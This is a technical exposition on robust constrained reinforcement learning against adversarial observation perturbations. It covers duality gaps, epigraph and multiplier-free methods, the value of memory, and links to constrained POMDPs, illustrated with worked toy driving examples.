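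The versions differ in whether the driver can earn more when nobody attacks. If the adversary can hide narrow road, it can show either N or W there, so the driver can go fast with probability at most 0.2 after either observation. The attack-free reward is then also at most 2. If the adversary can only raise false alarms, the policy that was optimal without an adversary stays within budget and still earns 6 when nobody attacks.

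| Version | Best policy | Worst-case reward | Attack-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total confusion | Fast with probability 0.2 always | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms only | Fast on W, fast on N with probability 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Missed alarms only | Fast with probability 0.2 always | 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the constant policy also guarantees 2, so attack-free reward breaks the tie. If a designer can fix only one kind of sensor error, the results in the table support fixing missed alarms. Starting from total confusion, eliminating missed alarms triples the attack-free reward, while eliminating false alarms gains nothing.

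Deterministic policies do much worse. Under total confusion or with missed alarms, a deterministic driver who goes fast after even one of the two observations has a worst-case cost of 5, so the only deterministic policy within budget is to always drive slowly, which earns 0. With false alarms only, driving fast on W and slowly on N is also within budget. It earns 5 without an attack, but an adversary who shows N everywhere reduces this to 0.

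The robust optimum also randomises in more situations. In an ordinary CMDP with one budget, randomising in one state is enough. Under total confusion, the driver has to randomise after both observations. If the adversary could choose among 100 observations on narrow road, any of which might also appear on wide road, the driver would have to randomise after all 100.

The reward lost to robustness shrinks as the budget κ grows from 0 to 5. In this range, the best reward is 2κ under total confusion and 5 + κ in the ordinary problem, so the loss is 5 − κ. The driver loses the whole reward of 5 when the budget is 0 and loses nothing when it is 5, because driving fast all the time is then allowed.

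### Whether the optimum uses the whole budget

In the road example, the robust optimal policies have a worst-case cost of exactly κ, just as the ordinary optimal policy had a cost of κ. Liu and colleagues' mixing argument also applies to the robust problem if the policy may depend on a coin toss at the start. An attack on a mixture of two policies can do no more damage to either one than the worst attack on that policy alone. The mixture's worst-case cost is therefore at most the weighted average of the two policies' worst-case costs, and its worst-case reward is at least the weighted average of their worst-case rewards.

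A stationary policy cannot randomize once at the start and then follow the result in later steps. This limitation makes no difference in a finite CMDP, but it can matter when an adversary perturbs the observations. Consider an undiscounted task with two moves, each either A or B, in which the adversary can always show the agent the same observation. Choosing A twice gives a reward of 5 and a cost of 10, choosing B twice gives a reward of 1 and no cost, and choosing one of each gives neither. The cost budget is 0.4.

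By the constant-policy result, it is enough to consider policies that choose A with the same probability a at both moves. The reward is 5a² + (1 − a)² and the cost is 10a², so the budget of 0.4 limits a to at most 0.2. Within this limit, the reward is highest at a = 0, where it is 1. The best stationary policy therefore always chooses B and uses none of the budget. Always choosing A would give a reward of 5, but its cost of 10 exceeds the budget. An agent can do better than the best stationary policy by tossing a biased coin once, then choosing A twice with probability 0.04 and B twice otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.16, and its expected cost is exactly 0.4. More general forms of memory can also help.

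### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Two papers argue that cases like the three-state example are rare and that the ordinary optimal policy is usually robust too. The first, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from Li, Panda and Xiang), considers only reward. Its result depends on a "consistency assumption" that the actions that are optimal without an attack are the same in s as in every state the adversary can show in place of s.

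The result has a short proof that doesn't need the operator used in the original proof. Let π* be a deterministic optimal policy of the ordinary MDP that breaks ties between actions by a fixed rule. By the assumption, π* takes the same action after seeing ν(s) as after seeing s, so no attack changes its behaviour. It therefore achieves the ordinary optimal value from every state even under attack. No other policy can achieve more under attack, because an attacked policy is still a policy in the ordinary MDP.

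Taken literally, the assumption holds on a connected state space, meaning one with no gaps, only if the same actions are optimal in every state. Suppose the adversary can move the observation by up to ε. Any two states in a connected space are linked by a chain in which each state is less than ε from the next. Under the assumption, consecutive states in the chain must have the same optimal actions, so all states must.

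*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the adversary to showing states in B(s) that have the same optimal actions as s. In the three-state example, this adversary could swap S2 and S3 but could never disguise S1, and the ordinary optimal policy would earn 100 from every state. The restriction avoids the problem with chains, but it excludes the attacks that made the example difficult.

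Li and colleagues argue that the restriction rarely matters. They prove that the full and the restricted adversary differ only in states within ε of a tie between optimal actions or of a jump in the optimal action-values. They estimate the volume of these states at around ε^d, where d is the dimension of the state. If the action-values are continuous and there are only finitely many ties, this estimate follows from their corollary.

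In two or more dimensions, it is hard to have only finitely many ties. Where the optimal action changes and the action-values are continuous, ties normally form a boundary between two regions, such as a curve in the plane. Finitely many points cannot separate a connected region of the plane, so if those were the only ties, a single action would be optimal everywhere except possibly at those points. If there is a boundary, the affected states form a strip around it whose volume is proportional to ε rather than ε^d. For example, if the optimal action changes halfway across a unit square and ε is 0.05, the strip covers 10% of the square, whereas a disc of radius 0.05 around a single tie covers less than 1%. The agent may also spend much of its time in the strip, for instance when driving close to a junction.

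The argument is more convincing for images than for imprecise sensors. In the Atari games that Li and colleagues studied, the attacks barely alter the picture, and a viewer can still see which way the ball or the cars are moving. Two game positions that call for different moves can also differ by more than the permitted change in the pixels, which would break the chains. In four games, agents trained with their method earned almost the same rewards with and without a standard gradient-based attack. This supports the claim for those games, although a stronger attack might have lowered the rewards more.

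The theory does not imply that ordinary training finds a robust policy. Li and colleagues (2024) construct a problem in which a network can estimate values accurately on average and choose the right action in almost every state, yet every state has a misleading observation within ε. If the largest error in the estimates is small, such observations exist only near the boundary between two optimal actions. They therefore train their agents to reduce the largest error instead of the average error.

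### Adding a budget to the consistency result

Neither paper's theorem includes a cost budget, and none of the work on SA-CMDPs discussed so far extends either theorem to include one. The road example shows that the consistency assumption cannot be carried over unchanged to the constrained problem. If only reward counts, driving fast is optimal on both narrow and wide roads, so the assumption holds even when the attacker can make either kind of road look like the other. But the optimal policy for the constrained problem has to treat the two kinds of road differently, and an attack raises its cost from 1 to 5.

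The assumption can instead be applied to the penalised reward r − λc, with λ at its optimal value, but it can then hold in some problems where the ordinary optimum is not robust. It correctly fails in the road example, where the optimal λ is 1, because driving fast and driving slowly are equally good on narrow road, while only driving fast is optimal on wide road.

The two tracks are an example when the budget is 1. The optimal multiplier is again 1, and either track has a penalised reward of 0, whether it is rough or smooth. Both actions are therefore optimal in both states, so the modified assumption holds even if the adversary can swap the observations. The ordinary constrained problem has an optimal reward of 1, but under attack every policy has a cost of 5, which exceeds the budget.

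The proof fails because of randomisation. An agent without a budget can choose between equally good actions in any way, so it can follow the same rule everywhere. Under a budget, these choices matter because they determine the cost. On the two tracks, the driver has to take the rough track with probability 0.1 on average, which is impossible without knowing which track is rough.

An optimal robust policy does exist under a stricter condition, namely that some optimal policy π* of the ordinary constrained problem has, in every state s, the same action probabilities after seeing s as after seeing any observation in B(s). Attacks then cannot change its behaviour, so its worst-case cost equals its ordinary cost, which is within budget. Any other robustly feasible policy also stays within budget under attack, so the policy and the attack together act as a feasible policy of the ordinary problem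 and earn at most V_r(π*). Hence π* is an optimal robust policy for the given starting distribution when reward is measured under the worst-case attack. If the true state is always a permitted observation, π* is also optimal when reward is measured without an attack.

The road with widths of 3 and 5 metres meets this condition if the sensor error is below 1 metre. Every reading on narrow road is then below 4 metres, and every reading on wide road is above 4 metres. The driver can always go fast when the reading is above 4 metres and go fast with probability 0.2 when it is below, which gives a reward of 6 and a cost of 1 under every attack. With an error of 1 metre or more, a reading of 4 metres could come from either kind of road. An adversary could then show that reading at every step, and the highest reward a stationary policy can guarantee drops from 6 to 2.

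## When methods for robust constrained processes apply

Even when an optimal robust policy is known to exist, a designer still needs a method for finding it. Researchers have actively studied robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities instead of the observations, since the mid-2000s. Their methods for evaluating a fixed policy carry over to SA-CMDPs, but most of their methods for finding the best policy do not. Some published guarantees have turned out to be wrong even for the robust processes they were meant for.

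### The robust CMDP and rectangularity

A robust CMDP replaces the single transition function p of a CMDP with a set 𝒫 of possible ones. The agent sees the true state, and the adversary, usually known as nature, picks p from 𝒫. In the version that Mankowitz and colleagues defined in 2020, the problem is

maximise min_p V_r(π, p) subject to max_p V_c(π, p) ≤ κ.

Nature may use one p to lower the reward and another to raise the cost.

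The set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if nature's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, which makes 𝒫 a Cartesian product over the states. It is sa-rectangular if nature can also choose separately for each action. For example, suppose an east wind makes one bend of a road dangerous and a west wind makes another dangerous. If the wind keeps its direction for the whole drive, at most one bend is dangerous. A rectangular set lets nature choose the wind at each bend, so both bends can be dangerous on the same drive.

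This pessimism makes the problem tractable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that rectangularity lets nature choose separately in each state, as an ordinary agent does. Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is then an MDP with nature as the decision-maker. Without rectangularity, finding the worst case is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming works whatever the rewards.

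If only reward matters and the set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. If the set is also sa-rectangular, one such policy is deterministic. An SA-MDP guarantees neither, as the three-state example showed.

| | Robust CMDP | SA-CMDP |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The true state | An observation from B(s) |
| What the adversary changes | Transition probabilities | Only the observation |
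| The adversary's options | The same set 𝒫 for every policy | The reactions that π has to the observations in B(s) |

### Evaluation has the robust form

Once π is fixed, showing the observation o in state s determines the expected cost ĉ(s,o) of the step and the transition probabilities p̂(·|s,o). The adversary therefore chooses from the set

M_s(π) = { ( ĉ(s,o), p̂(·|s,o) ) : o in B(s) }.

The adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, so these sets are rectangular. Finding the worst-case cost is a robust evaluation problem, and Grand-Clément's construction gives the same MDP for the adversary as before. This does not require the sets to be convex.

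The cost and the transition probabilities must come from the same observation. Suppose one false observation makes the driver hit a barrier, which costs 1 and ends the drive, while another lets the drive continue at no cost. The worst-case cost is 1, but if nature could combine the cost of the first observation with the transition of the second, the drive would cost 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Robust methods can handle this link, since *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows constraints that couple rewards and transitions.

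### Optimisation does not

The sets M_s(π) depend on the policy, unlike the set 𝒫 of transition functions in a robust CMDP. On the road with total confusion, the driver who is optimal without attacks lets the adversary choose between an expected cost of 0.2 and 1 on every narrow stretch. A driver who goes fast with probability 0.2 regardless of the observation leaves the adversary only 0.2.

In a robust CMDP, the effect of nature's choice also depends on the policy, but only on the action probabilities in the current state, so the agent can optimise one state at a time. In an SA-CMDP, M_s(π) depends on how the agent reacts to every observation in B(s), and the adversary may be able to show the same observation in other states. The robust Bellman operator would choose a separate reaction for each true state, which overstates what the agent can guarantee, as in the three-state example.

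A designer could freeze the sets at the current policy, solve the resulting robust problem and repeat. But each solution changes the sets for which it was optimal, so the procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

### A safe bound from action perturbations

One reduction is always valid in one direction. Suppose the total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|o) is at most β for every state s and every o in B(s). Now imagine a different adversary, who leaves the observations alone but can replace π(·|s) by any action distribution q within distance β of it. Every observation attack on π is one of this adversary's options. The worst-case cost under observation attacks is therefore at most the worst-case cost under these action perturbations, which satisfies

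V(s) = max over q within β of π(·|s) of Σ_a q(a) [ c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

Here c(s,a) is the expected cost of the step. Computing the maximum requires no search over observations. The adversary moves up to β of probability to the highest-cost action, taking it from the lowest-cost actions first. With continuous observations, the designer still needs a certified upper bound on β.

This bound uses the actual costs and transitions, so it is never looser than the spread-based or paired-run bounds. For the driver who goes fast with probability 0.2 on seeing N and always goes fast on seeing W, β is 0.8. Under total confusion, the action adversary raises the cost from 1 to 5, which equals the true worst case. That is an increase of 4, while the spread-based bound allowed an increase of 8.

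The adversary must be able to choose any q within distance β. Only letting it overwrite the agent's action with probability β can underestimate the cost. For example, suppose a driver goes fast with probability 0.2 on seeing N and 0.3 on seeing W, so β = 0.1. On a narrow road, an observation attack can raise the probability of going fast to 0.3, but overwriting one action in ten raises it only to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.28.

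The bound can overestimate the cost for two reasons. First, it doesn't account for which actions the false observations trigger. If the only false observation allowed on narrow stretches makes a slow driver stop, at no cost, the true worst-case cost is 0. But because β is 1, the action adversary can make the driver go fast on every narrow stretch, for a cost of 5.

Second, a single β applies the largest difference in every state. With false alarms only, the driver's reaction changes by 0.8 on wide road and not at all on narrow road. A single β of 0.8 gives a bound of 5, although the true worst-case cost is 1. A separate β for each state gives the correct figure.

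The choice also affects design. With false alarms only, a designer who uses one β for both kinds of road can certify an attack-free reward of at most 2, while separate values allow the optimal 6. In either case, the policy search cannot treat each state separately, because it has to keep reactions to confusable states within β of each other.

### Why the Lagrangian can fail

The Lagrangian is exact for an ordinary CMDP because V_r − λV_c is the value of a single process with reward r − λc, and is linear in the occupation vector. In a robust CMDP, it becomes

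L(π, λ) = min_p V_r(π, p) − λ ( max_p V_c(π, p) − κ ).

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the two terms may use different transition functions, so the usual proof no longer works. According to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), the occupation vectors under worst-case transitions need not form a convex set. The dual value is still an upper bound on the reward of any robustly feasible policy, but it may be higher than any single policy can reach, and this difference is the duality gap.

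*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. In s0, action a0 keeps the agent there, while a1 moves it to s1 with a probability that nature picks between 0.25 and 0.75. From s1, the agent always returns to s0. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in s0 and 1 unit of a second reward for each step in s1. The discounted total of the second reward must be at least ρ. The discount factor is 0.5.

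Let x be the probability of choosing a1 in s0. Nature minimises the main reward by making the move to s1 as likely as possible, and the second reward by making it as unlikely as possible. The worst-case values are

main reward = 16/(8 + 3x) and second reward = 2x/(8 + x).

The paper reports a gap of 21/22 for a threshold of ρ = 1, but no policy meets that threshold because the second reward is at most 2/9 in the worst case. The example works with ρ = 0.1. The best single policy then has x = 8/19 and guarantees a reward of 19/11 (about 1.727), while the dual value is 193/110 (about 1.755) at λ = 27/11.

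In the ordinary CMDP for the road, the optimal policy was among the policies that maximised the Lagrangian, but here it is not. For every λ, the Lagrangian is largest at x = 0 or x = 1, so a solver that maximises it exactly never returns 8/19. Ma and colleagues note that a gap alone does not prove that every primal-dual algorithm fails to converge.

Observation attacks can also cause a duality gap. In the earlier two-move task, where the adversary can always show the same observation, the best stationary policy earns 1, but the dual value is 1.16, attained at λ = 0.4. The road with total confusion has no gap, because the best policy reaches the dual value of 2. The optimal multiplier there is 2, twice its value without an adversary.

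### Working without multipliers

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), avoids multipliers. It adapts an earlier method for ordinary CMDPs, CRPO, and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint.
2. If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance δ, adjust the policy to improve that constraint.
3. If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the best recorded so far, adjust the policy to improve the reward.
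4. Otherwise, record the policy and its reward.

As written, the algorithm stalls at step 4 because it records the policy without changing it, so the same policy passes the same checks in the next round. An implementation should also update the policy there to improve the reward, as CRPO does.

After T rounds, the guaranteed error in the reward is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between two transition distributions that nature can choose for the same state and action. The bound on constraint violation has the same form. More training does not remove the second term, so the guarantee is useful mainly when nature has little room to change the transitions. This term was added after an online discussion of the manuscript exposed an error in the proof.

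In a grid-world test, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when the ground became slippery, while CRPO took the shortest path. In a simulated running task, RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method within the energy limit. The agents in these tests saw the true state. If an adversary attacked the observations, a designer could keep the switching rule and take the worst-case estimates from the adversary's MDP, but the convergence proof would no longer apply.

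### Drawing one policy per episode

Another way to close the duality gap is to draw a policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. Let α_i be the probability of drawing π_i. Against a fixed observation attack ν, the expected cost is

Σ_i α_i V_c(π_i∘ν),

which is linear in the probabilities α_i. The worst-case cost is the maximum of such functions over ν, so it is convex. The worst-case reward is the minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. Maximising a concave function under a convex constraint leaves no duality gap if some choice of α stays strictly within the budget. The same argument works for a robust CMDP, with p in place of ν.

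This calculation assumes that the adversary does not know which policy the agent drew. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one that introduced the SA-MDP) instead average each policy's own worst case, as if the adversary knew the draw. Their version is safer against an adversary who might recognise the policy from its first few actions, and it is easier to compute because each policy can be evaluated separately. Worst-case reward and cost are then both linear in α, and duality again holds if a strictly feasible policy exists.

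In this version, mixing policies reaches exactly the dual value of the single-policy problem. Mixing cannot raise the dual value, because the Lagrangian of a mixture is an average of its policies' Lagrangians, and by duality some mixture attains it. With one budget, two policies are enough. In the two-state counterexample, the agent chooses "always a1" with probability 0.45 and "always a0" otherwise, which gives a second reward of 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1 and a main reward of about 1.755. In the two-move task, the biased coin from the previous section reaches 1.16.

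When the transition function is known, some stationary policy matches the mixture's reward and cost. In the counterexample, that policy depends on nature's choice. Matching the mixture's main reward requires an x of about 0.373 when moving to s1 is most likely, and matching its second reward requires an x of about 0.421 when that move is least likely, so no single x matches both.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues draw policies at random, but only from deterministic ones. Under observation attacks, the options should include randomised policies too. In the three-state example, if the adversary knows which policy was drawn, a mixture of deterministic stationary policies guarantees at most 33.7 from S1, because no such policy guarantees more by itself. A single randomised policy guarantees about 60.7.

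The budget then holds only on average over the draw. In the two-move task, 4% of episodes have a cost of 10, which is 25 times the budget. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, which is usually defined over single stationary policies. If every policy in the draw must be robustly feasible, mixing has no benefit when each policy faces its own worst case.

With duality, the designer must also maximise the Lagrangian for a given λ. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that choosing the best action state by state does not solve this in general, even when the agent sees the true state. They use a shorter planning horizon to solve it for R-contamination sets, in which the next state can be arbitrary with a fixed probability.

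### The epigraph method

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues found a further problem with the Lagrangian. Even when there is no duality gap, gradient methods can get stuck, because the gradient for the reward and the gradient for the cost may cancel at a poor policy. They avoid adding the two by using the epigraph form, which sets a target for the objective. They minimise a cost; with a reward to maximise, the method looks for the highest target y that some robustly feasible policy can reach. For a given y, the larger of the two shortfalls is

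Δ_y(π) = max{ y − worst-case reward of π, worst-case cost of π − κ }.

A policy with Δ_y ≤ 0 is robustly feasible and earns at least the target y. The lowest achievable Δ_y never falls as y rises, so bisection can find the highest attainable target. At each target, an inner loop reduces whichever of the two shortfalls is larger.

On the road with total confusion, a driver who goes fast with probability p, whatever the observation, has Δ_y = max{ y − 10p, 5p − 1 }. The best p makes the two terms equal, which gives a minimum of (y − 2)/3. A search between 0 and 10 first rejects y = 5, where the best policy misses both the target and the budget by 1. It then rejects 2.5, accepts 1.25 and converges to 2, the optimal worst-case reward. The reformulation does not rely on duality, so in the two-move task it gives the correct value for stationary policies, 1, instead of 1.16.

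The authors originally claimed that their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about ε^(−4) evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. They have since withdrawn this guarantee. The proof assumed that gradient descent on Δ_y could get stuck only at an optimal policy. But when several worst cases tie, an average of their gradients can be zero even though no single gradient is. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states and two possible transition functions. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and every small change makes it worse, although another policy has a cost of 0.1.

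Observation attacks can cause the same failure. Raising the budget in the two-move task to 10 allows "always A", which earns 5. With a reward target of 3, "always B" falls short by 2. Choosing A slightly more often lowers the reward further, because one A and one B earn nothing. Gradient descent from "always B" therefore stays there, and bisection wrongly rejects the target.

Two parts of the result still hold. The epigraph form has the same optimal value as the original problem, and bisection is accurate as long as the inner solver is accurate. After K rounds of bisection, the errors in the objective and the constraints are at most twice the combined error of the solver and the evaluator, plus 1/((1−γ)2^K) when per-step costs lie between 0 and 1.

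No efficient inner solver can exist for all robust CMDPs unless P = NP. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard with sa-rectangular transitions. Their theorem covers problems with any finite number of constraints, so it does not show that problems with a single budget are hard. They also prove that gradient descent succeeds if every policy has a unique worst-case transition function, or if one worst case has action-values at least as high as all the others. These conditions would fit SA-CMDPs poorly, because a good policy often makes several observations equally costly, as the robust optimum does in the road example.

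The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tested randomly generated problems with five constraints, including some with five possible transition functions and others with an sa-rectangular set of them. The epigraph method found feasible, low-cost policies in every setting. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in the sa-rectangular setting, and averaging its policies failed in the setting with five transition functions.

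### Which results carry over

| Result for robust processes | Does it apply to an SA-CMDP? |
|---|---|
| Dynamic programming for the worst-case cost of a fixed policy | Yes, with cost and transitions chosen together |
| A stationary policy that is best from every state when only reward counts | No, because states share observations |
| Policy optimisation one state at a time | No, for the same reason |
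| Worst-case cost under action perturbations | Yes, as an upper bound |
| Zero duality gap for single stationary policies | No, and it can fail in robust CMDPs too |
| Zero duality gap when the agent draws one policy per episode | Yes, if a strictly feasible choice exists |
| RRPO's convergence guarantee | No, although its switching rule is usable |
| Epigraph form with bisection | Yes, given an accurate inner solver |
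| Efficient gradient descent for the epigraph problem | No, and the authors withdrew the claim for robust CMDPs |
| NP-hardness of deciding feasibility | Not directly, since the proof uses uncertain transitions |

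## Policies with memory and constrained partially observable processes

An SA-CMDP is difficult because the agent does not see the true state, as it would in a robust CMDP. In a constrained partially observable MDP (constrained POMDP), the agent also receives observations instead of states, and a known rule gives the probability of each observation in each state. An SA-CMDP is a constrained POMDP when the adversary's rule is fixed and known. The models differ when the adversary can respond to the policy, but constrained POMDP theory still helps to explain what an agent gains from memory and why the best policy is hard to compute.

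### A fixed and known adversary

If the adversary's ν is fixed and known to the agent, the problem is a constrained POMDP. The states, actions, transitions, rewards, costs and budget stay the same, and the probability of observing o in state s is 1 if o = ν(s) and 0 otherwise. If ν is random, this probability is ν(o|s). *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) describes the version without a budget as well known. The alternating training in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* includes the same case, because the agent trains against a frozen adversary.

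If ν is one-to-one, the agent can decode every observation. It can then choose action a with probability π*(a|ν⁻¹(o)), where π* is the optimal policy of the ordinary CMDP, and get the same reward and cost as without an attack. Suppose a faulty road sensor always swaps N and W. A driver who knows this always goes fast on seeing N, goes fast with probability 0.2 on seeing W, and earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 1. If the sensor starts working properly without the driver's knowledge, the same policy has a cost of 5.

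Other rules lose information. If the sensor is wrong on a random 10% of stretches, a driver who sees W still faces a 10% chance of narrow road. Always going fast on W incurs a cost of 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The driver can use the other half of the budget to go fast on N with probability 1/9, for a total reward of 5.56. This policy is optimal for random errors but not robust. An adversary who chooses when the errors occur can raise the cost from 1 to 5 by showing W on every narrow stretch.

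According to *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the main difference between an attacker and a POMDP's observation rule is that the attacker can adapt to the agent's policy.

### A game in which only the adversary sees the state

When the adversary can adapt and only reward matters, the agent and the adversary play a zero-sum game with one-sided information. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* converts this game into a form that an existing solver can handle. The solver requires both players to move at once, so the conversion splits each time step in two. The adversary picks an observation from B(s) in the first half, and the agent picks an action in the second. In each half, the other player has only a dummy action. Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, and dividing the rewards by √γ restores their original weights.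 The solver then approximates an equilibrium for a given starting distribution. The tests include the Atari game Freeway with a 12-step lookahead.

For a given starting distribution, the finite version of this game always has an optimal robust policy with memory. But even with unlimited memory, there may be no single policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether such a policy always exists. The earlier argument about their three-state example still applies, with sequences of observations in place of single ones.

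Memory is very useful in that example if the agent knows it starts in S1. It can take A2 once, which moves it to S2, and then take A1 forever. This earns 100 under any attack, whereas the best stationary policy guarantees about 60.7. If all three starting states are equally likely, memory doesn't help. An adversary who always shows the same observation keeps the three states equally likely whatever the agent does, so "always A1" remains the best policy, with a reward of 66.7.

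The paper has no cost budget, but its existence result still holds when one is added. Because of discounting, the first T steps determine reward and cost to any desired accuracy if T is large enough, and there are only finitely many histories and deterministic attacks of that length. Worst-case reward and cost are therefore continuous in the policy, as they were for stationary policies, and an optimum exists whenever some policy is robustly feasible. The solver is harder to extend, because different attacks can produce the lowest reward and the highest cost.

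### What memory gains on an alternating road

Now suppose narrow and wide stretches alternate, and the driver knows the first is narrow. The narrow stretches have a total weight of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and the wide ones 4.74. Under total confusion, the best stationary policy goes fast with the same probability after either observation. The budget of 1 limits this probability to 1/5.26 = 0.19, so the reward is 1.9.

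A driver who counts steps from 0 does not need the sensor. The road is wide at odd steps, so the driver always goes fast then, and goes fast with probability 0.19 at even steps. The cost is 1 and the reward is 4.74 + 1 = 5.74, the best possible reward even with a perfect sensor.

The gain depends on how predictable the road is. If the road switches between narrow and wide with probability 0.9 at each step, the driver's forecast gets worse over time. The chance of narrow road is 10% at step 1, 24% at step 3 and 34% at step 5, and it approaches 50%. The best plan is to go fast at odd steps up to step 11 and with probability 0.28 at step 13. This uses up the budget and earns about 3.47, compared with 1.89 for the best stationary policy.

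On the original road, where each stretch is independent of the others, memory does not help under total confusion. If the adversary always shows N, the driver cannot tell narrow road from wide, so the cost is half the reward and the reward is at most 2. Memory also does not raise the attack-free reward above 2, because an adversary who swaps N and W produces observations that look like truthful ones. Fast driving on seeing N must stay within the budget in case the sensor is truthful, and fast driving on seeing W must stay within it in case the adversary swaps them. Each therefore adds at most 1 to the reward, for a total of at most 2.

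These figures assume that the agent does not observe its rewards and costs during the run. A driver with a trustworthy cost meter would learn after each fast step whether the road had been narrow. If the road usually alternates, this would help the driver predict the next stretch.

Memory can also replace the coin toss in the earlier two-move task. The agent chooses A with probability 0.04 at the first move and then repeats its first choice, which gives the same reward of 1.16. More generally, Kuhn's theorem from game theory implies that an agent that remembers all its observations and actions can reproduce any random draw among policies. The duality gap that can arise for stationary policies therefore disappears when the agent has full memory and some policy stays strictly within budget.

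### Whether the adversary can change its rule

An SA-CMDP can also be described as a POMDP with adversarial observation probabilities, in which the adversary may choose any probability distribution over B(s) in each state s. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) study POMDPs with uncertain probabilities and prove that the best achievable value can depend on when the adversary's choices become fixed. In their example, a delivery drone with a dented blade drifts with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight, while changing wind can alter the probability at every step. Kraske and colleagues draw the same distinction between fixed and history-dependent errors.

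The difference matters because an agent with memory can learn a fixed rule. Suppose the first stretch of road is always narrow, and every later one is narrow or wide with equal probability. Under total confusion with a fixed deterministic ν, the driver learns from the first observation how ν labels narrow road, so any different observation must mean wide road. The driver starts slowly, then always goes fast when the observation differs from the first one and goes fast with probability 0.222 when it matches. The cost is at most 1 under every fixed rule, and the attack-free reward is 5.5.

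An adversary who can change ν during the drive shows N at the start and W on every later narrow stretch, which raises the cost to 4.5. By the same swapping argument as before, no policy that is robustly feasible against this adversary has an attack-free reward above 2.

The fixed deterministic adversary ν of Zhang and colleagues is enough to test a stationary policy, but a policy with memory may withstand every fixed adversary and still fail against one whose rule changes over time. A designer who gives the agent memory should therefore let the adversary use the full history too.

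### Two ways to summarise the past

A full history grows with every step, so an agent needs a summary. If it knows the observation rule, it can keep a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the current state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) is proportional to ν(o|s′) Σ_s p(s′|s,a) b(s).

If the rule is unknown, the agent can instead keep the set C of states that are consistent with everything it has seen. The update needs only the perturbation sets and a list of possible transitions:

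C′ = { s′ : o is in B(s′), and p(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in C }.

For example, suppose the road alternates but the driver does not know which type of stretch comes first, and the adversary can only raise false alarms. The set is {N, W} until the driver first sees W. That observation must be true, so the driver knows every stretch from then on. Under total confusion, the set would always be {N, W}.

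*On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) studies how to minimise the highest total cost that any sequence of disturbances can cause. It shows that the set of possible states is a sufficient summary if cost arises only at the end. If costs accumulate, the agent must also keep track of the highest cost it may already have incurred for each state in the set.

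Suppose a car is in the left lane with a past cost of 2 or in the right lane with a past cost of 0, and the driver doesn't know which. Braking would now cost 1 in the left lane and 0 in the right, while steering would cost 0 in the left lane and 2 in the right. The driver should steer, because the highest possible total cost is 2 with steering and 3 with braking. A driver who considered only the next cost would brake instead, since the highest next cost is 1 with braking and 2 with steering.

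The set also doesn't include how likely each state is, so a policy that relies on it alone is too cautious when the budget is on expected cost. Suppose a random 1% of stretches are narrow and the adversary can show anything. Always driving fast gives a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.1. A driver who relies on the set alone has to treat every stretch as narrow, so they can drive fast with probability only 0.1, which gives a reward of 1.

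An agent that keeps every belief some allowed ν could produce is also too cautious if it prepares for the worst one after each observation separately. On the original road with total confusion, either observation could mean that the road is certainly narrow. A driver who assumes this every time again earns only 1. But half of the road is wide whatever the adversary shows, so the driver could earn 2 within the budget.

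### Why the best policy is hard to compute

McMahan and colleagues model defence as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best response. They warn against preparing for only one announced attack, because the attacker could lie about its method to lure the agent into a policy that suits the attacker. When the attacker's only goal is to minimise the agent's reward, the solution is the same as in the zero-sum game.

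Computing even an approximately optimal defence has been proved NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations. The proof starts from any POMDP in which each state s produces a single observation o(s), and sets B(s) = {o(s)}. The adversary then has only one option in each state, so the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP. The POMDP hardness results cited in the proof cover approximately optimal deterministic policies and exactly optimal randomised stationary ones. Randomised stationary policies are often needed under a budget, and the cited results do not rule out approximating the best one efficiently.

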